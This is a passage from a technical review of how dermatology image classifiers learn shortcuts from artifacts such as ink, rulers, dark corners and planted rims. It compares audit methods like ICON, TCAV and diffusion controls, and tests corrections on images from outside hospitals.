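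Software that inserts an artifact also records which pixels it changed. The Berlin group used such records in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* to check maps of where a network detects an artifact. For the black circle that imitates a microscope's rim, the maps overlapped poorly with the inserted area because the networks responded mainly to the circle's edge. A tester can therefore know which artifact was inserted without knowing exactly which part of it the network uses.

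### Ten networks and a black rim

In August 2026, Rane and colleagues tested their method, ICON, with the same kind of rim. They removed the 795 images labelled as having a real microscope rim from ISIC 2019 and made nine altered copies of the rest. Software drew a rim on 10% of the melanoma images in the first copy, 20% in the second, and so on up to 90%. They then trained one VGG-16 network on the unaltered set and one on each copy.

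To estimate how much each network relied on the rim, they compared its balanced accuracy on test images with rims at the same rate as in its training data and on test images without rims. The rims raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at a 10% rim rate, and by 7.0 points for the one trained at 90%.

This scale is rough because the gain depends on how many test images have a rim and how strongly the network responds to one. The network trained at 40% gained only 1.3 points, but the Berlin group's networks, trained with the circle on 20% of melanomas, lost more than half their accuracy when every test image had it.

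### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON starts from the fact that a layer's activations vary from image to image. It divides that variation among a list of named concepts and the diagnosis, in four steps:

1. Take a few hundred test images with a label for every concept and for the diagnosis. Record one layer's activations, and rescale each column of numbers to the same average and spread.
2. Find a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the layer's units that vary together as much as possible. Subtract what this pair accounts for, then look for the next pair, and stop when a new pair would add almost nothing. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
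3. For each pair, enter the labels one at a time to explain the sum of units, starting with the label that has the largest weight. Credit each label only with what it adds to the labels already entered.
4. Scale each credit by the part of the layer's variation that its pair covers, and add up the credits for each label. The rest is the unexplained share.

Suppose the melanoma label has a correlation of 0.7 with some sum of units, so it explains 0.7² = 49% of that sum's variation. Rims have a correlation of 0.6 with melanoma in the audit images, but the units don't respond to rims. The rim label will still have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with that sum, and by itself would seem to explain 18% of its variation. ICON enters the melanoma label first and credits it with the 49%. The rim label then explains no further variation, so it gets a score of zero.

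### What the ten networks showed

Rane and colleagues audited all ten networks with a list of nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes. They used the same test images for each network, and 10% of the melanomas in those images had a rim. At the output, the rim's share rose from about 0% for the network trained without rims to 43%.

These percentages leave out the variation that the 18 labels together did not explain. In the output, that was about 55% for the network trained without rims and 42% for the one trained at 40%. In the hidden layers, it was about 80% or more.

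Both networks encoded the rim in their early layers, as any network might when given images containing a black circle. In the network trained without rims, the rim's share disappeared over the last few layers, while in the other it persisted to the output. An audit of a single hidden layer could have missed this difference.

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a layer's activations. The better a probe detects a concept, the more important the method rates it. As the link between rims and melanoma in the audit images grew stronger, the probe's share for the rim on the network trained without rims rose to as much as 12%, while ICON's stayed below 1%. When nearly every melanoma has a rim and few other images do, a probe can detect rims by detecting melanomas.

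In a further test, the team audited the network trained with rims at 40%, using audit images where a timestamp often accompanied the rim. No training image had a timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. Ordinary concept activation vectors gave it from 0.5% to 11%, varying widely between similar sets of audit images. Vectors computed as a difference between average activations gave it about 9%. Pahde, who also co-wrote the ICON paper, had proposed those vectors because they point in a truer direction, but that evidently doesn't help when two artifacts appear together.

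### Is the right answer really zero?

Rane and colleagues reason that a network trained without rims can't have learned to rely on them, so any importance a method gives the rim is a false alarm. This is probably close to the truth, but they inferred it from the training data and did not test it by scoring the same picture with and without a rim. Nauta and colleagues found that their retrained network still reacted to patches that were no longer in its training images.

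The training images probably also contained similar artifacts. The team removed 795 images with a rim, but Wegley and colleagues counted more than eleven times as many with dark corners, from which a network could learn something about black edges.

ICON keeps false alarms low by assigning variation that two labels share to the label with the larger weight. This rule can also hide a shortcut, because if a network relies on the rim and nearly every melanoma in the audit images has one, ICON may attribute the rim's effect to the diagnosis. The ten-network comparison used audit images in which the correlation between rims and melanoma was only 0.30, and only the test for false alarms used stronger correlations, up to 0.94. An auditor should therefore prefer images in which the suspected artifact is only weakly correlated with the diagnosis.

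Rane and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they could measure each concept's true share in a layer. They generated small pictures of coloured shapes and trained 90 networks on them. Of the 100 concepts they defined, only 15 affected the pictures. They calculated each concept's true share from how much the layer's activations varied with it, then scored each method's error on a scale from 0 (every share right) to 1.

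ICON had the lowest error in both hidden layers tested, at 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. Even so, an error of 0.34 means that ICON assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concepts. At the output, an ordinary statistical measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, which makes it practical for dermatology, where artifact labels are scarce.

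### Test classifiers with a confounded target

A planted rim can't show whether an audit correctly identifies medical signs. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues addressed this problem by training test classifiers to detect a single criterion each. They wanted to know whether turning up one of their diffusion model's seven controls reveals what a classifier uses. If a classifier detects blood vessels, the blood-vessel control should raise its score more than any other control.

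They wrote the pass criteria into their code before running the audit. The right control had to have the largest effect in at least three of four starting settings for the other controls, and a network trained on shuffled diagnoses had to respond much more weakly than the melanoma classifiers.

The first two test classifiers were trained to recognize pigmentation and blue-white veil. Their labels came from another network that scored every ISIC 2020 image for each criterion. Images in the top quarter of scores became positive examples, and those in the bottom quarter became negative ones. The pigmentation classifier passed in all four settings but the veil classifier failed in all four, so the audit was not valid by the team's own rule.

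The test classifier turned out to be at fault. Blue-white veil is so rare that only 41 of the 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more for it. The top and bottom quarters therefore differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and by 1.12 in pigment network, in the opposite direction. The classifier had presumably learned the larger differences. The blood-vessel control raised its log-odds by 4.9 and the veil control by only 1.2, so the audit may have described the classifier correctly.

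TCAV also passed on the same veil classifier, but the team had picked its example images using the same veil scores, so the examples had the same hidden differences as the training labels. A method can therefore pass a badly made test because it has the same flaw, and a sound method can fail that test.

### Matched pairs

Rahman and colleagues paired their images to remove the hidden differences. For each image that scored high on the target criterion, they looked for one that scored low on it but had the same diagnosis (melanoma or not) and similar scores on the other six criteria. The two groups then differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations on the target criterion and by at most 0.158 on any of the others.

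They trained four networks for each of the four criteria whose controls had worked best: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression. The audit identified the right target for all 16 networks, and for 13 of them it did so in all four starting settings.

Sixteen out of sixteen is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the four networks for each criterion learned from the same pairs of images, so there were only four separate tests. The labels also came from the network whose scores had guided the diffusion model's training, so the same error could have affected both the classifier and the control.

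The team therefore repeated the test with labels from a second network. The audit passed for all 12 classifiers of pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation. The team could not test regression because the second set of labels gave only 37 matched pairs and the rule required 50.

Both labelling networks were trained on the same Derm7pt images, so they may share some errors. On PH2, whose expert labels come from another hospital, the second labelling network had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.92 for streaks, regression and veil, but only 0.58 for telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one. A classifier trained on its pigment-network labels may therefore detect the presence of a pigment network rather than the irregularity that worries doctors.

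### Why TCAV recovered fewer targets

TCAV passed on a classifier if the right criterion had the highest score, and differed significantly from random vectors, in at least six of eight settings. It passed on 11 of the 16 matched classifiers. When the team retrained a classifier from a different random start, the average correlation between TCAV's results for the two versions was 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the diffusion audit.

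Rahman and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the layer used. In a ResNet-50, only an averaging step and one weighted sum follow the last block, so the gradient there is the same for every image. Suppose that gradient is (2, −1). With the concept vector from the earlier TCAV example, (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 0.4 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. With a slightly different vector, (0.4, 0.92), the derivative is 0.8 − 0.92 = −0.12 for every image, and the TCAV score is 0. Because no value in between is possible, a small change in the vector can change the result from the concept always raising the class score to never raising it.

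Default settings can cause this problem. When the team ran the TCAV tool in Captum, a public software library, on the last layer, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1, and TCAV did not pass for any of the three matched classifiers they tried.

Saturation can't fully explain TCAV's five misses, though. Four of them were the vision transformers, whereas the constant-gradient argument applies to the study's two convolutional designs. The difference-of-averages vectors might have done better, but the team didn't test them.

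A much simpler method also got 16 out of 16. It fits a linear formula that predicts a classifier's score on real photographs from the measured strength of each criterion and the average colour, then picks the criterion with the largest coefficient. The conditions favoured this method because matching had removed most of the correlation between criteria, which is the usual source of error in such a formula.

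The formula and the diffusion audit disagreed on the six original ISIC 2020 melanoma classifiers, whose training images had not been matched in this way. The formula ranked blood vessels first and gave regression a negative coefficient for every classifier. In the diffusion audit, pigmentation and regression had the largest effects, and blood vessels had little effect.

### Eighteen networks trained on shuffled diagnoses

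Any response that an audit reports for a network trained on shuffled diagnoses is background noise. Rahman and colleagues first tested the diffusion audit on one such network, and the audit seemed to pass. The network's largest response was 2.3% of the melanoma classifiers' usual response, far below the 25% limit.

This comparison was misleading because the shuffled network's scores hardly varied. Their standard deviation on real photographs was 0.12, against 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the team divided each network's responses by the standard deviation of its scores, the 2.3% rose to 47%. The figure for TCAV, whose scores don't depend on spread, was 83%.

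They then trained 17 more shuffled networks, which exposed further weaknesses in the diffusion audit:

- The significance test counted 13% of the shuffled networks' responses as positive and significant. It treats the generated images as separate pieces of evidence, although a single network scored them all.
- The pass mark for the matched classifiers would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.
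- Eleven of the 18 responded most to the pigmentation control, though usually weakly.

An auditor learns very little just from finding that a melanoma classifier responds more to pigmentation than to anything else. The size of the response matters more. In units of each network's own spread, the six melanoma classifiers' average response to the pigmentation control was 1.01, while 95% of the shuffled networks were below 0.88. The melanoma classifiers' average is still above that level, but by a smaller margin than in the raw numbers.

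The team also computed a stricter measure, the target's effect minus the largest other effect, divided by the spread. For pigment network and blood vessels, it separated all the matched classifiers from every shuffled network, and for pigmentation it separated seven of eight. For regression it was close to zero, so the four regression classifiers had passed the ranking test only narrowly. The team chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

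### Controls that change several things

The pigmentation control shifted the veil by 7.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for pigmentation itself. It also raised streaks by 3.2, and the blood-vessel control lowered pigment network by 1.1.

Rahman and colleagues tried to separate these effects by fitting the change in a classifier's score to the measured changes in each criterion and in colour. In the six ISIC 2020 classifiers, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the response to the pigmentation control. Colour accounted for about as much as pigmentation itself, which is consistent with the sensitivity to tint that DeGrave and colleagues found.

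For blood vessels, the control's total effect was close to zero in most classifiers. The fit suggests that the added vessels raised the score by 0.40 to 1.25 log-odds, while the accompanying changes lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. An auditor who looked only at the total could wrongly conclude that the classifiers ignore blood vessels. The measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the scores, so this account is incomplete.

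### A green dot that landed in one place

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) plants an artifact in a classifier designed to be readable. The classifier puts 144 learned units on top of a general-purpose image network whose weights stay fixed. Each unit adds evidence for one or more diagnoses. Training then groups the units into six axes, each with two poles that favour different diagnoses. The score for each diagnosis is exactly the sum of the evidence from the six axes and a fixed constant, so an artifact can affect the score only through these axes.

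The shortcut was a green dot drawn at a random position on images from HAM10000. In the strong version, 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions had a dot. In the weak version, the dot was smaller and appeared on 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the other lesions. The reversed test moved the dot from the melanomas to the other lesions.

| Measure | Strong dot | Weak dot |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy lost on the reversed test | 25.1 points | 11.5 points |
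| Share of the dot's effect on one pole | 83% | 74% |
| Reversed test, before and after removing that axis | 58.1% → 78.0% | 75.3% → 80.5% |
| Change on images without dots after the removal | +1.6 points | +1.2 points |

To find the pole, the team scored each image with and without the dot and measured how much each of the six axes contributed to the rise in evidence for melanoma. Because adding the dot is an intervention, the comparison establishes that the classifier relied on it. Removing the most favourable of the other axes slightly lowered accuracy on the reversed test, so the gain was specific to removing the correct axis.

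The repair removed only part of the dot's effect because some of it lay on other axes. A classifier trained without dots scored 84.9% on the reversed test, about seven points more than the repaired classifier in the strong version.

Grouping the units made a large difference. Of the 144 separate units, 12 together accounted for 80% of the dot's effect, and the strongest accounted for less than a tenth of it. A second network trained from a different random start used mostly different units. An auditor who checks channels one by one, as some channel-naming tools encourage, could easily overlook a shortcut spread over so many units.

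This test was easier than a real audit. The team located the pole by adding and removing the dot, which only someone who already suspected the dot could do. An image–text model then ranked "a green dot" first among possible names for that pole, but the list included dots of six colours. Someone who knew nothing about the dot would have had to name all 12 poles from a list that might not mention dots. The method also applies only to classifiers built this way, so it can't be used to audit Moleanalyzer pro or a smartphone app.

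### How far a planted artifact stands in for a natural one

The studies used different kinds of target, and no method has faced all of them.

| Method | Planted artifact that the network had learned | Network that had not learned the target | Medical criterion as the target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | share rose from about 0% to 43% | below 1% | not tested | Rane and colleagues |
| Linear probe | small, inconsistent differences | up to 12% | not tested | Rane and colleagues |
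| Concept activation vectors | small, inconsistent differences | up to 11% for a timestamp | 11 of 16 | Rane and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues |
| Diffusion model's controls | not tested | ranking accepted 4 of 18 as pigmentation detectors | 16 of 16 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Six-axis classifier | 74% to 83% of the effect on one pole | not tested | not tested | Huang and colleagues |

ICON has the best record on planted artifacts, and the diffusion controls have the best record on medical criteria. Results in different columns aren't directly comparable, because a black rim and an irregular blood vessel are very different things to find.

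A planted artifact also tends to be much easier to find than a natural one. When Pahde and colleagues added the timestamp from *Navigating Neural Space* to every test image, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.54. Pasting real plasters into every test image reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 0.84 to 0.79. Plasters appear with only one diagnosis in ISIC 2019, as the timestamps did, so a less consistent link to the diagnosis doesn't explain the smaller drop. A likelier reason is that printed timestamps all look alike, whereas plasters vary in colour and shape. Natural shortcuts are sometimes strong too. Coloured patches caused Nauta and colleagues' network to miss most of the cancers.

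The planted links between artifacts and diagnoses are usually far stronger than natural ones. With the 1,113 melanomas in HAM10000, the green dot's correlation with melanoma works out at about 0.76 in the strong version and 0.58 in the weak one, while the published correlations of rulers and dark corners with malignancy range from 0.09 to 0.27. The MONET tests likewise used planted medical terms that separated the training classes perfectly. A method that misses a conspicuous artifact with a strong link is unlikely to find a faint one, so a failure in these tests is more informative than a success.

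A linear probe raised the most false alarms when the rim's correlation with melanoma was close to 0.94, and an auditor would rarely find a correlation that high in a public collection.

Whether an audit finds a shortcut also depends on where the shortcut appears in the image. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, clustering ordinary attribution maps picked out the black circles, which always surround the lesion, but not the rulers. A test on circles alone would therefore have overstated how well the method works.

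None of the three 2026 studies planted a colour cast in skin images, although tint affected all five classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited. The experiment would be simple, since software can tint any share of the melanomas pink. The tint would be hard for ICON to detect unless "pink" was on its list of concepts.

There is less evidence on shortcuts that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues found that one of their six axes mostly separated excised lesions from lesions that doctors had only monitored. Doctors excise the lesions that worry them, so this axis could be a shortcut. The classifier's AUC was 0.983 on images where this history agreed with the diagnosis and 0.963 where it didn't. The gap was below the limit of 0.05 that they had set beforehand, so they judged that the axis was not a shortcut. The same test on their chest X-ray classifier found a gap of 0.225 for the direction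 in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient. These comparisons don't change any images, so they are weaker evidence than the test with the dot.

The only natural shortcut that ICON has been confirmed to find is outside dermatology. ICON identified the patient's sex as the main influence on a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The same check can be run for rulers or dark corners in ISIC 2019 by retraining on images chosen so that the artifact is equally common in melanomas and moles.

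## Corrections tried on images from other sources

Retraining a network on balanced data can confirm that it relied on a feature, but a clinic also needs to know whether the corrected network does better on the clinic's own photographs. Some teams have tested their corrections on another hospital's images, and others on different images from the archive they trained on.

### Unlearning ink and rulers one at a time

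The Campinas group tried to make one network unlearn seven artifacts at once, but the network stayed near chance on their trap split. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, who objected to that design, treated ink and rulers separately. They trained on 35,574 dermoscopic images from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC challenges. A colour filter found most of the ink, and they found the rest by hand. The filter failed on rulers, probably because hairs have similar pixel values, so they labelled all the rulers by hand.

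They compared three methods. In each, a side classifier learns to detect the artifact from the main network's features:

- Learning Not To Learn, the method used in Campinas, reverses the side classifier's training signal.
- Turning a Blind Eye alternates between two steps. First the side classifier learns to detect the artifact. Then the main network learns to diagnose while adjusting its features so that the side classifier can only guess.
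- A hybrid uses both the guessing penalty and the reversed signal.

If the side classifier gives ink a probability p, the guessing penalty is −½(ln p + ln(1 − p)). It is 1.20 when p is 0.9 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when p is 0.5.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei could not retrain Moleanalyzer pro, so they built a network with a similar fault by deleting every benign training image with ink and adding 20 altered copies of each malignant image with ink. They did the same for rulers, with 18 copies. They tested on the 130 Heidelberg lesions, none of which came from ISIC. The images from the scale-bar experiment were not public, so they pasted rulers onto the unmarked Heidelberg images. The Heidelberg team had earlier found no significant difference between pasted rulers and real ones.

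The table gives the average AUC over six training runs.

| Training | Ink experiment, unmarked | Ink experiment, marked | Ruler experiment, no ruler | Ruler experiment, with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not To Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

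All three methods recovered some, but not all, of the lost AUC. *Turning a Blind Eye* did little against ink. Its gain of 0.015 was smaller than the variation between runs, and its accuracy on the marked images was 83.6%, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training. A program that always answered "benign" would have scored 82.3%. The hybrid did much better against rulers, raising accuracy from 68.2% to 89.9%.

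This test is good evidence that unlearning can reduce reliance on an artifact, because the lesions came from another hospital and each appeared with and without the artifact. However, the fault was extreme, since every inked training image showed a cancer. The unmarked lesions were also so easy to classify that the test could hardly have shown any loss of accuracy in ordinary diagnosis.

### The same methods on clinical photographs

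For a second experiment, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei went back to the original ISIC images, without the deletions and copies, and used a larger network, ResNeXt-101. They tested it on three sets of clinical photographs:

- the clinical half of the Interactive Atlas, with 1,011 lesions;
- 852 photographs from the Asan Medical Center in Seoul, mostly of South Korean patients;
- 100 photographs from MClass, a benchmark that German dermatologists had also diagnosed.

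| Feature unlearned | Method | Atlas | Asan | MClass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 0.616 | 0.768 | 0.744 |
| Ink | Learning Not To Learn | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.799 |
| Ink | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.658 | 0.768 | 0.851 |
| Ink | Hybrid | 0.583 | 0.679 | 0.774 |
| Rulers | Learning Not To Learn | 0.616 | 0.705 | 0.759 |
| Rulers | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.846 |
| Rulers | Hybrid | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.882 |
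| Camera type | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.674 | 0.857 | 0.768 |

Unlearning ink or rulers never improved the AUC on the Asan photographs, and in one case lowered it by 0.137. It always helped on MClass, but that set has only 20 malignant images, so an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07. On the Atlas, only Turning a Blind Eye helped. On the Atlas's dermoscopic images, which are closer to the training data, all six corrections did worse than ordinary training, though the difference was tiny for rulers.

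Of the three methods, Learning Not To Learn removed the most of the ink effect in Heidelberg but did worst on the Asan photographs. The method that removed the least had the highest AUC on every clinical set. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different networks and training images. Still, scores on images from other sources were evidently a poor guide to how well each method suppresses ink. Ink has almost no correlation with melanoma in ISIC 2019. If that also holds for the 2017 and 2020 images, the ordinary network may have relied little on ink, leaving little for the methods to correct.

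The largest gain on the Asan photographs came from unlearning camera type, for which the researchers used image size as a stand-in. But with a ResNet-101, the same correction lowered the Asan AUC from 0.704 to 0.617. The researchers report AUCs in two places for what seems to be the same set-up, Learning Not To Learn applied to camera type, and these differ by up to 0.028. Smaller gaps in the table may therefore be chance.

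Their main comparison overstates the gains because it measures the corrected ResNeXt-101 networks against an uncorrected EfficientNet-B3, which had an AUC of only 0.477 on the Asan photographs. The table above uses the matching baseline from their appendix.

They also trained networks with two side classifiers. One pair, aimed at camera type and ink, lowered the AUC on the Atlas's dermoscopic images from 0.819 to 0.573. This supports their suspicion that the seven classifiers in the Campinas study interfered with each other.

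### Rules written by a person

Yan and colleagues let a person write rules such as "never use dark corners". To find artifacts to write rules about, they first clustered heat maps using spectral relevance analysis with two changes. They converted each map into spatial frequencies and attached the photograph to it, so that the clusters depended less on where an artifact lay. A person then named each cluster.

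In a network trained on ISIC 2019 and 2020 images, the clusters exposed dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. In SynthDerm, a set of artificial lesions, only the melanomas have surgical markings, and the clusters correctly showed that a network trained on these images relied on the markings.

They tested their rules on ConfDerm, five datasets with 3,576 images in total, all from ISIC 2019 and 2020. The rise from 60.9% to 83.2% for dark corners was therefore measured within one archive.

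Enforcing the rule with a penalty during training gave the 83.2% accuracy. Editing the dark-corner concept out of the finished final layer instead gave only 54.9%, lower than with no correction, because the edit also harmed performance on benign lesions.

Their only external test was on DDI, and it concerned skin tone, not artifacts. The rule against using dark skin raised AUC from 0.634 to 0.646 on the whole set. AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.688 on the middle skin tones, which is within the variation between runs. The test was not entirely external, because the team started from the weights of DeepDerm, which was trained on images from the same Stanford sites.

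### Painting dark corners out, or painting them in

Pewton and colleagues compared two remedies for dark corners. One fills the corners of the test images with plausible skin, and the other adds artificial dark corners to the training images, with either a hard edge or a gradual one like that in real photographs. They trained a network on about nine-tenths of 6,126 images without dark corners, validated it on the rest, and tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners. Half of the images in each set showed melanomas.

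| Correction | AUC, all test images | Sensitivity and specificity, all | Sensitivity and specificity, large corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 90%, 23% | 99%, 1% |
| Corners filled in test images | 0.65 | 84%, 34% | 72%, 50% |
| Hard-edged corners in training | 0.66 | 91%, 29% | 96%, 13% |
| Soft-edged corners in training | 0.66 | 73%, 49% | 39%, 80% |

The uncorrected network classified almost every image with large dark corners as melanoma, although none of its training images had them. It can't have learned a link between dark corners and melanoma, so this is not a shortcut in the strict sense. It may have treated any large dark area as a sign of melanoma, as Moleanalyzer pro perhaps did.

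Training with soft-edged corners overcorrected. The network classified most of the benign lesions with large corners as benign but missed 61% of the melanomas. Its AUC on those images was 0.63, compared with 0.58 without correction. Much of the apparent improvement in specificity therefore came from a shift of all the scores towards "benign". The best AUC for large corners was 0.71, from a network trained with hard-edged corners and tested on filled-in images.

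On validation images without corners, the uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.88. Neither correction brought the AUC close to that on the test images, so the corners probably explain only a small part of the gap. The test images differ in other ways, such as the devices that took them and the lesions they show. The training and validation images also included 220 melanomas added from Fitzpatrick17k but no benign images from that source, which could have taught the network another shortcut.

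The test set comes from the public collections that supplied most of the training images, so results on it are weak evidence of performance at a new hospital. They also show again that heat maps can mislead. On images with large corners, the network trained on hard-edged corners had heat maps that were brighter over the lesion than those of any other combination tested, yet it wrongly flagged 87% of the non-melanomas.

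Filling the corners may also leave traces. When Pewton and colleagues raised the contrast of some of the images, they saw faint patterns in the black areas, radiating from the edge of the lens. They suspect that the patterns come from light leaking from the lamps around the lens. A network could respond to them even though a person sees only black.

### Repainting the skin

Attia and Mukherjee needed an outline of each lesion before they could repaint the skin around it in their training images. In CAMEO, they took the outline from heat maps:

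1. Compute heat maps for each training image, then recompute one after adding noise too faint to see. If the map moves too much, mark the image as unstable. This happened for 24.8% of 3,000 images.
2. Blank out the upper right of the maps, where HAM10000 images often show a ruler, and combine them into an outline of the lesion.
3. Make one repainted copy of each stable image and two of each unstable one.

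Over five training runs, swapping the background lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 8.2 points on average and the corrected network's by 2.1. This test favoured the corrected network, because the researchers made the swapped test images in the same way as the repainted training images. On real images of dark skin, the correction made almost no difference.

A correction can create a new shortcut. An early version of the method filled the background with a single flat colour. The resulting network was 78.7% accurate on ordinary test images but 56.4% accurate on images with swapped, textured backgrounds. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to use the flat colour as a cue.

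The reversed training signal, aimed at the brightness of the image border, gave 73.4% accuracy on swapped backgrounds, about the same as ordinary training (74.5% on average). Step 2 would need changing for other collections, because a ruler at the lower left would remain in the maps and could end up inside the lesion outline.

### Corrections that adjust a finished network

Most of these methods require the original training images. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a finished network and a small labelled dataset, at most a quarter of the size of the original training set. It estimates how much each parameter contributes to correct diagnoses and how much to differences between patient groups. It then trains the network for a few more epochs, making the largest changes to the parameters that contribute mainly to the differences, and partly resets and retrains the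 final layers.

The team tested the method on four outside dermatology datasets, correcting for skin tone, gender and age. They found it fairer than nine competing methods, with similar or better diagnostic accuracy. The same procedure could in principle correct for ink, given a small set of images with and without ink, but the skin-tone result is no evidence that this would work.

*EPVT* targets artifacts and outperformed competing methods on four outside datasets. It gives a vision transformer an extra learned input for each group of training images, such as those with dark corners, and another that all groups share. The comparison measured how well the models diagnosed new images, but did not measure how much each artifact still affects the score.

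### Why a better outside score can mislead

Suppose a hospital that supplied no training images photographs 100 melanomas and 200 moles, each with and without ink. The table gives made-up counts of the lesions that each of three networks flags as malignant.

| Network | Melanomas, clean skin | Melanomas, inked | Moles, clean skin | Moles, inked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80 | 95 | 40 | 100 |
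| Correction A | 80 | 95 | 20 | 80 |
| Correction B | 80 | 81 | 40 | 46 |

Correction A halves the false alarms on clean skin, but ink still adds 60, as it did before. The correction may have made the network less sensitive to this hospital's lighting, which has nothing to do with ink. Correction B removes nearly all of the ink effect, though it brings no gain on clean skin.

Colour, equipment and the mix of diseases differ between hospitals, so a correction can raise a classifier's score on outside images by helping it handle any of these. This may have happened with the Asan photographs, where unlearning the camera type helped and unlearning ink did not.

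Suppose that doctors at the outside hospital ink 80% of melanomas and 10% of moles, and photograph each lesion once. The uncorrected network has a balanced accuracy of about 85%, and the network with correction B about 80%. Correction B worked, but it appears to have done harm because ink is still a useful clue at this hospital.

This situation is likely to be common, because doctors in other countries also mark suspicious lesions. Testing on such images from an outside source can't expose the shortcut, and neither can testing on images without the artifact, because nothing in them triggers the response. Rane and colleagues point out that a correlation from the training data may be absent at the clinic that uses the network. A single outside set doesn't show how the network will perform at a clinic with different habits.

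### What a decisive test would contain

A test that could settle whether a correction worked would need:

1. **Several hospitals that contributed nothing to the network.** They should supply no images for training, for the starting weights or for choosing settings. Choosing settings with the test data would have raised the Campinas pipeline's score.
2. **Each lesion with and without the artifact.** Two photographs of real skin are best. Pasted artifacts are a reasonable substitute if they leave the lesion uncovered. Wegley and colleagues have drawn masks around the hair, rulers, ink and dark corners in ISIC 2019, which would let a tester cut out real artifacts. A tester should also include artifacts from elsewhere, since Moleanalyzer pro reacted very differently to six kinds of scale bar.
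3. **Controls for the edit itself.** A patch of skin texture pasted in the same place would measure the effect of pasting. A second, unaltered photograph would measure ordinary variation, which changed 7.5% of Moleanalyzer pro's verdicts.
4. **Several training runs of both networks, with thresholds fixed in advance.** Otherwise a shift of all the scores, like the one from soft-edged corners, can pass for a correction.
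5. **Enough cancers.** If the true sensitivity is 90%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either side with 23 melanomas, as in the Heidelberg set, and about six points with 100.
6. **A feature that the correction did not target.** After unlearning ink, a network might rely more on rulers or on colour, so the tester should change those too.

The main result would be how much each lesion's score changes when the artifact appears, before and after the correction. A successful correction would shrink that change to about the difference in score between two ordinary photographs of the same lesion, without changing sensitivity or specificity on clean images. The Heidelberg ink test by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei comes closest to this design. It used paired images from an outside hospital and six training runs, but it covered only one hospital and 23 melanomas, and the researchers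 had deliberately introduced the fault.
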